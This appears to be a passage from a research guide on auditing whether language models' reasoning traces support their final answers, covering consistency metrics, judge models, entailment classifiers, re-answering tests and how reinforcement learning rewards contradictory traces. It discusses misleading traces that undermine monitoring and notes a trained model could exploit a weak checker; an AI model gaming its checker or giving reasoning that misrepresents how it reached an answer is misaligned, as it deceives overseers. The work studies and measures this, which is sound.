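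Sometimes a trace derives a value that is not among the options, and the model picks the nearest one. If the trace derives 47 and the model answers 45, the auditor should count a contradiction unless the trace explains the approximation. The auditor should also be careful with similarly worded answers. *CORA* treats "orange" and "light orange" as different answers in its colour puzzles.

For multiple-choice questions, the auditor should compare what the options say rather than their letters. A trace that concludes "mercury" supports the answer B in the metals question, even if it never mentions B. If the trace says "C, mercury", the auditor should go by "mercury", because the reasoning was about the metal. This rule fails when the options appear only in an image. Jia and colleagues found that a text-only judge could then flag a consistent response because it could not connect the letter to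 the choice the trace described. The checker should abstain unless the auditor can supply the text of the options.

### Metrics and denominators

After standard reinforcement learning on the law questions, Lin and colleagues counted the following responses on their validation set:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 951 | 285 | 1,236 |
| Wrong answer | 513 | 365 | 878 |
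| Total | 1,464 | 650 | 2,114 |

These counts give several different rates.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall inconsistency rate | 650 / 2,114 | 31% | How often does the trace fail to support the answer? |
| Correct-but-inconsistent rate | 285 / 2,114 | 13.5% | How often does an outcome label reward such a response? |
| Inconsistent share of correct answers | 285 / 1,236 | 23% | How much of the data would remain inconsistent after filtering for correct answers? |
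| Reliability-conditioned accuracy | 951 / 2,114 | 45.0% | How often is the answer both correct and supported? |
| CoT-answer consistency rate | 1,464 / 2,114 | 69.3% | How often does the trace support the answer? |

The 31% matters most to someone who monitors a model by reading its traces, since a misleading trace is a problem whether or not the answer is right. It overstates how often training rewards inconsistent reasoning, because 365 of the 650 inconsistent responses had wrong answers and received no reward. The right figure for that is 13.5%. If training rollouts resembled these validation responses, a group of eight would contain about one rewarded response with an inconsistent trace. The 23% applies to anyone who builds a dataset by keeping only correct responses, or who takes the chosen responses in preference pairs from them.

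Jia and colleagues define reliability-conditioned accuracy as ordinary accuracy minus the correct-but-inconsistent rate, which here is 58.5% − 13.5% = 45.0%. Lin and colleagues report the same quantity as Acc⁺. Huang and colleagues' CoT-answer consistency rate equals 100% minus the overall inconsistency rate if both treat missing conclusions the same way. *FACT-E* (2026) uses a similar name, "CoT-to-Answer Consistency", for a judge's confidence that a trace leads to the *correct* answer. A trace that derives the wrong answer −11 and then gives −11 as its answer should score low on that measure, although it is consistent.

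Papers don't always use the same denominator, so an auditor may have to convert their figures. Ovalle and colleagues report that 8.9% of one model's correct answers to questions in Korean were inconsistent. The model got 80.3% of the questions right, so its correct-but-inconsistent rate, measured over all questions, was about 7.2%. Two models can have the same correct-but-inconsistent rate even if different shares of their correct answers are inconsistent. The rate is 10% for a model with 20% accuracy if half of its correct answers are inconsistent, and also for a model with 80% accuracy if one in eight is.

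Accuracy among consistent responses, which *CORA* reports as ConsAcc, is a poor measure of progress. With Lin and colleagues' full method, which includes the consistency penalty, correct and consistent responses rose from 951 to 1,150. But wrong and consistent responses rose from 513 to 840, so ConsAcc fell from 65.0% to 57.8%. Reliability-conditioned accuracy better reflects the improvement, rising from 45.0% to 54.4%.

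## Checking traces with a language model

Calculating any of the rates in the last section requires a verdict on every response, and *CORA* had about 719,000 responses from training alone. A language model can supply the verdicts, and it doesn't have to be especially strong, because the task is mostly reading comprehension.

Lin and colleagues make the same argument about their law and medicine questions. A trace usually contains phrases such as "Option A is correct", which a general-purpose model can understand without knowing any law. During training, they tried the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a grader of reasoning errors and as a consistency checker. With the grader, the trained model's answers were correct and consistent with its reasoning 51.1% of the time, about the same as after training on answers alone (51.4%). With the checker, the figure was 56.0%, but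 that run also began with a short stage that rewarded the model for discussing the options one at a time, so the checker may not account for the whole improvement.

### The procedure

1. Split the response into trace and final answer. Keep the final answer and the reference answer out of everything the checker sees.
2. Give the checker the question, the text of any options and the trace, and ask for the trace's last conclusion. Ask it to quote the sentence it relied on, and allow it to reply that there is no conclusion.
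3. Extract the final answer separately, with a program if possible, and put it in the same form as the conclusion. For multiple-choice questions, this means replacing the letter with the text of the option.
4. Compare the two under written equivalence rules, such as those in the last section. A program can settle exact matches. A model can compare the rest, seeing only the question and the two short answers.
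5. If either the conclusion or the final answer is missing, abstain from a verdict on whether they agree, and record which one was missing.

Hiding the final answer from the checker matters because many traces are vague. A checker that has already seen the answer 10 may interpret a vague trace as leading to 10. Lin and colleagues give their checker the question and the reasoning, presented as a student's work, but not the final answer. The checker names the options that the student believes are correct, and a program then compares those options with the final answer.

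Jia and colleagues use nearly the same steps, including the abstention, but their judge reads the whole response, including the final answer. The judge in *CORA*, GPT-5, also reads the whole response, and it extracts both the conclusion and the answer before comparing them. For benchmark questions, *CORA* leaves the reference answer out of the prompt and instructs GPT-5 not to work out the right answer itself. *CORA* also differs in counting a missing conclusion as inconsistent. To find out whether hiding the final answer matters, an auditor can have the judge check a few hundred responses with and without the final answer and read the ones where the verdict changes.

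### A worked example

One response printed in *CORA* answers a question about where a kangaroo is in a picture with three overlapping shapes. Option B is "In the circle and in the square but not in the triangle", and option C is "In the triangle and in the square but not in the circle". The trace works through how the shapes overlap and ends with the kangaroo in the square and the triangle but not in the circle. This matches option C, but the final answer is B.

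The checker receives the question, all five options and the trace. It returns the trace's conclusion, "in the square and the triangle, not in the circle", and quotes the trace's last sentence. It returns no letter because the trace doesn't contain one. Separately, a program finds the letter B in the final answer and looks up that option's text. The order of the shapes doesn't matter, so the trace's conclusion is equivalent to option C rather than B, and the verdict is a contradiction.

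The auditor needs the reference answer only at this point. It is B, so the response counts as correct but inconsistent. The checker never saw the picture and did not assess where the kangaroo was.

### How large the checker has to be

To test how small a checker can be, Lin and colleagues measured how many inconsistencies three small models detected, treating the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, as correct.

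| Checker | Parameters | Inconsistencies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 94% |

The two smallest models are not good enough, even for this simpler task. The problem is worse if the verdicts serve as a reward, because a model in training can learn to exploit a weak checker. These figures are only detection rates, and a checker that flagged every response would score 100%, so an auditor also needs to know how many consistent responses a checker flags.

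The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3's own verdicts also matters. Lin and colleagues had one person judge 100 responses in each of the two subjects, and the correlation between the person's verdicts and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.61. They call this relatively high, but it seems low for a model used as the ground truth. If both gave yes-or-no verdicts and each flagged 31% of the responses, a correlation of 0.61 would mean that they agreed on about 83% of responses and that DeepSeek-V3 caught about 73% of those the person flagged. Some of the disagreement may come from the person's mistakes, since there was no second reader to compare with. The 7-billion-parameter model detects nearly everything that DeepSeek-V3 detects, but it may detect well under 94% of the real inconsistencies.

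Larger models may still be worth using. *VIDEOP2R* compares judges of several sizes on a different reading task, deciding whether a written description of a video contains enough evidence for the correct answer. On 200 descriptions labelled by people, Llama 3.1 was right 82% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 88% with 70 billion and 91% with 405 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95%.

### Agreement with human readers

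The most direct test of extraction is the *VIDEOP2R* pilot, in which annotators agreed on 95% of 400 traces. Claude 3.7 extracted the right answer from 96.5% of them. That is about the highest accuracy the test can measure, given how often the annotators disagreed. All the questions were multiple choice, though, and conclusions are probably harder to extract when the answer can be any number or phrase.

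An error rate of 3.5% matters more when contradictions are rare. If the checker misreads a consistent trace, it nearly always produces a false contradiction. *VIDEOP2R* reports average mismatch rates between 1.5% and 21.5% for different models. Extraction errors at a rate of 3.5% could account for all of a 1.5% mismatch rate, but they can't explain a rate of 21.5%.

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of human experts on two benchmarks. They gave the model the trace and the final answer together. The model judged the whole of each benchmark, while the experts judged a sample of 50 questions from each.

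| Model | MathVista, judge | MathVista, experts | MMVU, judge | MMVU, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 88% | 82.3% | 86% |
| After standard GRPO | 81.3% | 82% | 79.7% | 82% |
| After GRPO with a consistency reward | 87.5% | 90% | 82.8% | 86% |

Each figure is the share of responses judged consistent. The experts' figure is higher in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, so GPT-4o-mini may flag slightly too many responses. But in a sample of 50, one response is two points, so the gaps are two responses at most. The comparison also covers only the overall rates. Two readers could each flag nine of the 50 responses, with none in common, and the table would show both at 82%.

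Jia and colleagues inspected their judge's verdicts by hand and describe the errors they found, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

Older scores are much lower, but they are now mainly of historical interest and aren't comparable with the 96.5% for Claude 3.7. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 52.2% at detecting self-contradictory reasoning, and four computer science students scored 66.7%. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right.) The study used a broader definition, under which GPT-4 and the students had to grade the reasoning as well as find its conclusion. The students did poorly even with definitions and six examples of each kind of error, which suggests that the definition was part of the problem.

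In that study, GPT-4's F1 score was 25.3% when the researchers simply asked it whether the reasoning was self-contradictory, and 52.2% when they asked about each kind of error separately and combined the replies. This supports breaking the task into small questions, as the procedure above does.

Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 was released in early 2025, so a current model should extract conclusions at least as well. The auditor should still test it on the dataset in question, because many of the remaining errors come from how the traces and questions are written.

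### Errors to look for in an audit

If a question's answer options appear only in an image, a text-only judge can't read them, and the audit will show a high contradiction rate on one benchmark or type of question, whichever model wrote the responses. The flagged traces describe a shape or a graph, and their final answers are bare letters. Searching for multiple-choice questions with no option text before running the checker should find most of the affected items.

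**Late revisions.** A judge may mistake an early provisional answer for the conclusion, even though the trace later revises it. The correction may be brief or incomplete, as Jia and colleagues found. The procedure asks for a quotation so that a program can locate the quoted sentence and the auditor can read the flagged responses in which it falls well before the end. If traces get longer during training and contain more provisional answers, this error could look like a rising rate of contradiction.

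Some of these late changes are real contradictions. On open-ended questions, Jia and colleagues saw responses that derived one result and then boxed a different number without any new derivation. To distinguish these contradictions from the other late changes, the auditor has to read the text between the quoted sentence and the final answer.

A checker can misread a trace when the question is phrased negatively. One question in *CORA* shows five buildings made of cubes and asks which one *cannot* be made from a given building by moving a single cube. The trace concludes that none of the five can be made, and the final answer is A. This conclusion implies that all five options are correct, but a careless checker would record that the trace rejected them all. Only one option can be right, so the trace doesn't support A over the others, and the correct verdict is "unsupported". Such checking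 errors should be most common in questions containing words such as "not", "cannot" or "except". The prompts in *CORA* warn the judge about negation and about equivalent descriptions from different viewpoints, such as "the cup is in front of the plate" and "the plate is behind the cup".

**Summaries that disagree with the analysis.** Lin and colleagues show a response to a law question whose correct options are A and C. The trace considers each option in turn, accepting A and D and rejecting B and C, but then states that the correct options are A and C, which is also the final answer. A checker will find a contradiction if it combines the judgements on each option, but not if it takes the last stated conclusion. Under the rule in the last section, the reasoning is flawed but consistent with the answer. The auditor may still want to count such cases separately, since anyone who reads the trace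 to learn why the model chose C will find an argument against C. These cases are likely to show up as disagreements between two checkers, or between two prompts for the same checker.

A capable checker model may solve the question itself and report its own answer as the trace's conclusion. This error most distorts the correct-but-inconsistent rate. If the correct answer is 10 and a trace derives −11 but answers 10, a checker that reports 10 as the derived value hides the contradiction. The same error makes a trace that derives −11 and answers −11 look inconsistent. The resulting table has too few contradictions among correct answers and too many among wrong ones. To test for this, the auditor can take some consistent traces on easy questions, change the conclusion to a wrong value everywhere it appears, and see whether the checker reports that wrong value.

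A related error occurs when the checker has to pick one of the listed options. If a trace derives 47 and the nearest option is 45, the checker will probably report 45, which hides a contradiction if the model also answered 45. *CORA*'s prompts for labelling training responses avoid this by telling the checker to copy the trace's value even if it isn't among the options.

### Correcting the measured rate

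The auditor can check a sample by hand to see how much these errors matter and to correct the rate. The sample should be drawn at random from both the flagged responses and the ones that passed, because the flagged responses alone can't show how many contradictions the checker missed. The auditor should shuffle the two groups together and have people judge them without knowing the checker's verdict. These readers should follow the same procedure as the checker, writing down the trace's conclusion before they see the final answer. A second reader should judge at least some of the same responses, to show how often people disagree.

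Let $f$ be the share of responses that the checker flagged, $a$ the share of flagged responses that the readers found inconsistent, and $b$ the share of passed responses that they found inconsistent. The corrected rate is

$$\hat r = f a + (1-f)\,b$$

Suppose a training run produces 10,000 rollouts, of which 6,000 have correct answers, and the checker flags 720 of those. Before correcting for the checker's errors, the correct-but-inconsistent rate is 7.2% of all rollouts. The auditor has people read 200 of the flagged responses and 300 of the 5,280 that passed.

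| Checker's verdict on correct answers | Responses | Read by hand | Found inconsistent | Estimated total inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 540 |
| Passed | 5,280 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 106 |
| Total | 6,000 | 500 | | 646 |

The corrected rate is 646 out of 10,000, or 6.5%. Among correct answers, it is 10.8%. A quarter of the flags were wrong, but the correction is small because the checker's false alarms and misses partly cancel. If the auditor plans to delete the flagged responses, the wrong flags matter more than the total.

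The sample also gives a margin of error. If $n_f$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of flagged and passed responses read, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{f^2\,a(1-a)}{n_f} + \frac{(1-f)^2\,b(1-b)}{n_p}}$$

In the example, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 9.2% to 12.3% of correct answers, or 5.5% to 7.4% of all rollouts. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from the passed responses, because each miss in the sample represents about 18 responses in the dataset. If the auditor had read 400 flagged responses and 100 passed ones and found the same percentages, the interval would have been about 60% wider. If the auditor had found no misses in the 300 passed responses, as many as 1% of all passed responses could still be misses, which here would be about 53 responses.

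Sometimes the auditor has no hand-checked sample from the dataset, only the checker's error rates on similar data. Let $s$ be the share of inconsistent responses that the checker flags and $c$ the share of consistent responses that it passes. If the true rate is $r$, the measured rate $m$ includes both real detections and false alarms:

$$m = r s + (1-r)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

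*CORA* reports both error rates for a small trained classifier, measured against GPT-5's labels. The classifier did much better on visual puzzles than on mathematics, so a measured rate of 20% would imply very different true rates of self-contradicting reasoning in the two domains.

| Data | Inconsistent responses flagged, $s$ | Consistent responses passed, $c$ | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
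| Mathematics | 75.7% | 86.1% | 20% | 9.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 97.5% | 97.1% | 20% | 18.0% |

On mathematics, this classifier would flag about 14% of responses even if none were inconsistent. A measured rate of 10% would give a negative corrected rate, which could mean that the error rates don't apply to the new data. The formula needs separate rates for misses and false alarms, so a single accuracy figure, such as the 96.5% for Claude 3.7, isn't enough.

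Correcting the checker's results with error rates measured on other traces is riskier than measuring the rates on a new hand-checked sample. The error rates can change even within one training run, as the trained model's traces become longer or change in style. An auditor who wants to know whether contradictions have become more common should hand-check responses from both the start and the end of training.

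## Entailment classifiers and tests that answer again from the trace

A prompted judge has to read each trace and write out its findings, which takes a lot of compute when a training run produces hundreds of thousands of rollouts. An entailment classifier needs much less compute because it only outputs a probability. Other tests remove the final answer and have a model answer again from the trace, to check whether it gives the same answer.

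### Consistency as entailment

A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) if a reader who accepts the text would conclude that the statement is true. *CORA* applies this to a question $q$, a trace $t$ and a final answer $a$:

- Premise: "Question: $q$; Thinking: $t$"
- Hypothesis: "The final answer is: $a$"

Suppose the trace derives X = −11 but the final answer is 10. The trace, used as the premise, entails "The final answer is: −11", even though −11 is wrong, but not "The final answer is: 10". For multiple-choice questions, the premise should also include the options, because otherwise the classifier can't match "B" to mercury.

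Standard entailment models assign one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. *CORA*'s classifier has only two, because it labels a trace that reaches no conclusion as inconsistent. An auditor who wants to count contradictions and unsupported answers separately needs a third label or a second check on the responses labelled inconsistent.

Researchers used entailment models to evaluate reasoning before reinforcement learning on outcomes became common. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used an off-the-shelf model to estimate the probability that any two steps of a solution contradict each other, and scored the solution by its worst pair. It treated the final answer as the last step, so a contradiction between the derivation and the answer would lower the score. But any correction along the way would also lower it, and the model could wrongly flag any of the 1,225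 pairs in a 50-step trace.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, split each step into premises and a conclusion and checked whether one entailed the other. They also measured how much each step $s_i$ helped a model predict the answer $\hat a$ that the solution actually gave:

$$\log p(\hat a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(\hat a \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A step that derives −11 should make the answer 10 less likely and get a negative score. The correctness metrics did well on errors researchers had inserted into solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for added negations. On model-written GSM8K solutions, the best correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36. Neither paper tested specifically for contradictions between trace and answer.

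### The classifier in *CORA*

The training data came from four Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which the team trained with GRPO on spatial questions, mathematics problems and visual puzzles. Versions of each model from early, middle and late in training answered the training questions, producing the roughly 719,000 responses that GPT-5 labelled. The team sampled about 90,000 of these, balanced by task, label and stage of training. They held out a fifth of the sample for testing and used the rest to fine-tune ModernBERT-large, a small model that classifies text.

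The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87.3% of the held-out responses, a figure that doesn't account for GPT-5's own mistakes. The published error rates imply that about half of the held-out responses are inconsistent. In most real datasets the share is much lower, so a larger fraction of the classifier's flags will be wrong.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 responses are inconsistent and that the classifier is right 87.3% of the time on both kinds. It flags about 52 of the 60, but also about 119 of the 940 consistent responses, so only 31% of its flags are right. If 23% of the responses are inconsistent, as Lin and colleagues found among correct answers to law questions, 67% of the flags are right. With $r$, $s$ and $c$ as in the last section (the true rate, the share of inconsistent responses flagged and the share of consistent responses passed), the general formula is

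$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)(1-c)}$$

The classifier's two error rates differ slightly. By the published rates, pooled over the three tasks, it flags about 84% of inconsistent responses and passes about 90% of consistent ones, so its flags are a little more reliable than in the simple calculation, which assumed equal error rates. The differences between tasks are larger.

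| Data | Inconsistent responses flagged | Consistent responses passed | Flags that are right if 6% are inconsistent | Flags that are right if 23% are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates assumed | 87.3% | 87.3% | 31% | 67% |
| All three tasks | 84% | 90% | 36% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 75.7% | 86.1% | 26% | 62% |
| Spatial questions | 87.4% | 91.1% | 38% | 75% |
| Visual puzzles | 97.5% | 97.1% | 68% | 91% |

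If 6% of responses are inconsistent, three in four flags on mathematics are false alarms, so deleting every flagged response would remove far more good data than bad.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more contradictions. Because the classifier learned from balanced data, a response that scores 50% is probably consistent in a dataset where only 6% of responses are inconsistent. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate on balanced data, a response in that dataset has to score above 94% to be more likely inconsistent than not.

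*CORA* also compares the classifier with GPT-4o-mini, but only as a source of rewards during training. On a spatial benchmark, the model trained with the classifier's scores answered 78.2% of questions correctly, against 75.3% for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini's scores. However, 6.0% of the first model's responses were correct but inconsistent, compared with 3.9% of the second's. The paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini may have relied on its own knowledge when scoring. The comparison covers a single task and doesn't show which of the two detects contradictions more accurately. The stronger argument for the classifier is that it takes little enough compute to run on every rollout.

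### Long traces

*CORA*'s configuration caps the classifier's input at 2,048 tokens, although ModernBERT can take 8,192. The lower cap probably did little harm, because the team limited responses to 512 tokens in mathematics and 1,024 in the other tasks. Current reasoning models write much longer responses. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths of about 1,800 tokens on GSM8K, 3,100 on MATH-500 and 6,400 on OlympiadBench.

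If the software cuts off the end of a long trace, it removes the conclusion first. The classifier would then probably flag many of these traces, so if traces grow longer during training, truncation could look like a rise in contradictions.

When a trace is too long for the classifier, it is usually better to cut the beginning than the end. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models answer questions about several passages after removing parts of their traces. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the trace gave accuracy within 2.0 points of that with the full trace, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Those traces were short, so this is only indirect evidence about long ones. Even so, an auditor with a 2,048-token limit should keep the question and fill the remaining space from the end of the trace. The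 auditor could instead raise the limit, but the classifier would then need new training and test data of matching length.

The classifier is also worth testing on pairs with known labels. The auditor can create contradictions by taking consistent responses and replacing each final answer with a different one from another response to the same question. If the classifier passes many of these, it may be relying on how plausible the answer looks and making little use of the trace.

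### Asking for the answer again

Yu and colleagues developed *TrAC* to predict whether an answer is correct, but part of it also works as a consistency test. The test removes the original answer, closes the trace and adds the words "The final answer is". The same model then writes a new answer of at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The test counts the two answers as agreeing if they are equivalent.

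In the worked example, the model is asked to solve 3(x − 2) = 24. In its trace, it divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get x = 10. But it returns 8, having copied the intermediate value by mistake. When the answer is removed and requested again, the model gives 10, which reveals the contradiction.

A text comparison would also catch this example, because the trace states that x = 10. Answering again from the trace is more useful if the trace stops at "add 2 to both sides". A judge looking for a stated conclusion would have to abstain, but a model continuing from the trace can finish the calculation. The probabilities of the new answer's tokens also show how strongly the trace supports that answer. The trace has more or less settled the question if 10 gets a probability of 95%, but not if it gets 40%.

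Across five mathematics benchmarks and six models, the new answer agreed with the original for 87.6% of correct responses and only 24.7% of incorrect ones. A disagreement does not necessarily mean that the response contradicted itself. In one test on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B always chose the most likely token for both the original response and the new answer, which removes random variation, yet the two agreed only 77.1% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be contradictions, but others probably come from the changed ending. For example, the fixed cue leaves no room for the explanation that many models write before the final answer.

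The model can also make the opposite error, agreeing with the original answer whatever the trace contains, because it solves the problem afresh or already knows the answer. Yu and colleagues tested this by having the model answer from the question alone. They measured each version of the test by the chance that it ranks a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The version with the full trace scored 0.834 and the question-only version scored 0.734, so much of the signal doesn't depend on the trace.

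An auditor should therefore ask the model for the answer both with and without the trace. For the response that derives −11 but answers 10, if the model gives −11 with the trace and 10 without it, the trace evidently supports −11. If the model gives 10 both times, its agreement with the original answer is no evidence that the trace supports 10.

Using the same model to answer again from the trace has another drawback. If it has learned to give an answer it computed internally, regardless of its derivation, it may do so again. The test would then miss the kind of contradiction that outcome rewards are most likely to preserve.

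Sampling several new answers shows whether a trace determines the answer, but it doesn't solve this problem. In Wang and colleagues' self-consistency sampling, the model continues a truncated trace several times, with slight noise added to the image, and the score falls as the number of different answers rises. The original answer isn't counted, so a trace that leads to −11 every time gets the best possible score even if the response answered 10. An audit should also compare each new answer with the original.

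### When the second model repairs the trace

A different model won't share the first model's tendencies, but it may correct the trace it is supposed to follow. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* while generating realistic wrong solutions for simulated school students. They tested whether each solution led to its wrong answer using a method called forward consistency, which hides the end of the solution and instructs a model to continue it while preserving every mistake.

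| Model continuing the flawed solution | Gives the student's wrong answer | Gives the correct answer | Gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with examples | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 corrected most of the solutions despite the instructions, and giving it examples made almost no difference. The much smaller fine-tuned Llama model was far better at following a mistake through to the end, but it had trained on solutions from the same dataset and might do worse elsewhere. The models may also correct fewer solutions when given complete traces, because these solutions were missing one or two lines and the models had to do some of the mathematics themselves.

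When the model answering from the trace repairs the reasoning, the test misses contradictions in responses with correct answers and flags consistent wrong responses as inconsistent. A prompted judge that solves the question itself causes the same errors. With a repair rate of 70%, an audit would miss about 42 of every 60 contradictions in responses with correct answers. The auditor can measure the repair rate on consistent responses with wrong answers, since a model that follows the trace should return the same wrong answer.

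Hiding the last lines can also expose a conclusion that was added to fit the answer. Ikram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a solution that ended in 4 to a problem about plastic spoons. The solution correctly derives 10, then subtracts 6 for no good reason and concludes 4. A text comparison passes it because the conclusion and the answer are both 4. If the subtraction is hidden, a model continuing from the rest has no reason to reach 4. A trace in training data could similarly derive −11, add an unexplained adjustment and conclude 10. Such an adjustment counts as flawed reasoning rather than a contradiction.

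Whether a model follows a trace also depends on how the trace is presented. Li and colleagues tested what models do when a trace and the evidence disagree. In one example, a model wrote its trace after reading a passage with an altered birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and was then given the original passage and had to answer. When the researchers put the trace in each model's own thinking section and had the model continue from there, the models repeated the trace's conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. When they instead supplied the trace as text in a new request, with the passage after it, the models followed the evidence far more often. For gpt-oss-20b on one dataset, the share of conflicts in which it did so rose from 24.0% to 78.0%.

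For two of the three models that answered both ways, most of this difference was due to whether the trace or the evidence came last. A test of a trace's conclusion should therefore place the trace after the question and have the model continue directly from it. An auditor who pastes the trace into a new request and puts the question at the end will get more answers that the model worked out for itself.

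### Shuffling the options

For multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues keep the trace but change the order of the options. If the trace supports mercury, the model should still choose mercury after it moves from B to D. For a model $M$, an image or video $x$, a question $q$, a trace $t$ and a shuffling function $S$, the option-shuffling consistency rate over a dataset $D$ is

$$\mathrm{OSCR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x, q, t) = M(x, S(q), t)\big]$$

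The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results on three video benchmarks.

| Model | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| After standard GRPO | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| After GRPO with a consistency reward | 17.3% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

These rates are far too low to measure contradictions. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.3% of the first model's responses on MMVU consistent, but only 31.4% kept the same answer after shuffling, so at least half must have been judged consistent and still failed the shuffling test. Standard GRPO even lowered the judged consistency on MMVU while raising the shuffling rate.

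Huang and colleagues attribute the low rates to how the traces end. Many close with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C is a different option, so a model that follows the trace's last sentence gives a different answer even though the original response was coherent. The 5.9% agreement rate on TempCompass supports this explanation, since choosing at random among four options would give about 25%. An auditor can avoid the problem by replacing each letter in the trace with the text of its option before shuffling.

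Option order can also change an answer without any contradiction. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling questions with 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options that were not serious candidates still changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers. The auditor therefore needs to measure the failure rate on traces already known to support their answers, and should count only failures above that rate. Those failures can reveal choices that depend more on an option's position or letter than on what the trace says about it, which a text comparison doesn't look for.

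### Choosing and combining the checks

| Check | Cost | Answer format | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | A language model reads every trace | Any | Text of the response | Mistakes an early answer for the conclusion |
| Entailment classifier | Very low per response, but needs many labelled examples first | Any format in its training data | Text of the response | False alarms when contradictions are rare |
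| Answering again, same model | About 2% more time in *TrAC* if the system stores its work on the trace, 16% if not | Short answers | The original model, with the ability to continue its trace | Repeats the contradiction or solves the problem afresh |
| Answering again, different model | A language model reads every trace and writes a short answer | Short answers | Text of the response | Repairs the trace |
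| Option shuffling | One extra short answer, which added 24% to training time for Huang and colleagues | Multiple choice | The original model, with the ability to continue its trace | Flags coherent traces that name a letter |

For a single audit of a few tens of thousands of responses, the simplest choice is to run a prompted judge on every response, because building a classifier like *CORA*'s would take more labelling than the audit itself. The classifier is worth building when the auditor wants to check every rollout in a long training run, or several runs on similar tasks. It works best as a first stage, with a judge checking the responses it flags.

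If 6,000 of 100,000 correct responses are inconsistent, the pooled error rates imply that the classifier flags about 5,060 of them, along with 9,100 consistent responses. The judge then reads about 14,200 traces instead of 100,000. If it catches 95% of the inconsistent responses and wrongly flags 3% of the consistent ones, about 4,810 correct flags and 270 false alarms remain. The share of flags that are correct rises from 36% to about 95%. This assumes that the classifier and the judge make unrelated mistakes, but a classifier trained on a similar judge's labels may well make some of the same mistakes.

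The cascade finds about 80% of the inconsistent responses. Most of those it misses are the 940 that the classifier passed, which never reach the judge. A lower threshold would reduce these misses but send more responses to the judge. The auditor also needs to check a random sample of the passed responses by hand, as in the last section, to estimate how many contradictions remain among them.

Tests that answer again from the trace are best kept for cases that reading can't settle, such as traces with no stated conclusion or an unexplained change near the end. The auditor can use a small model fine-tuned to follow mistakes, put the trace last in the prompt, and compare the model's answer with one from the question alone. If the two answers are the same, the test hasn't shown what the trace supports, and a person should read the response.

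## How often reinforcement learning rewards contradictions

Reading the rollouts from a training run is the most direct way to find out how often it rewards contradictions. Jia and colleagues did this for two runs, both starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. One run trained on GSM8K's text-only word problems and the other on ViRL, a collection of questions about images. A judge model checked 500 rollouts from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

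| Training data | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0–0.4% | At most 0.2% |
| ViRL | 6.2–10.8% | 2.4–5.6% |

The last column is the closest available measure of how often training rewarded these responses. On GSM8K, it is at most one rollout in 500. On ViRL, it is 12 to 28 in 500, or about one for every two to five questions if the model answers each question eight times. With samples of 500, the ViRL percentages could be off by up to two points, but the difference between the two runs is far too large to be chance. Like most published rates, these count unsupported answers as well as contradictions, so "inconsistent" is a more accurate label than "contradictory".

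A contradiction rate near zero doesn't rule out flawed reasoning that agrees with its answer. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 problems that four 1.5-billion-parameter models had all answered correctly. The auditors found unresolved errors in 32% of the reasoning traces from the model trained with standard GRPO.

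### The course of a training run

In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL for two passes through the data and tested it on 500 questions from each of five image benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose by nearly as much, from 1.7% to 6.2%. After training, about 12% of the correct answers came with a trace that did not support them, compared with 3.5% before. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent hardly changed (47.3% before, 47.4% after). On MMMU, a test of general reasoning, that share fell from 52.6% to 48.2% even though accuracy rose slightly.

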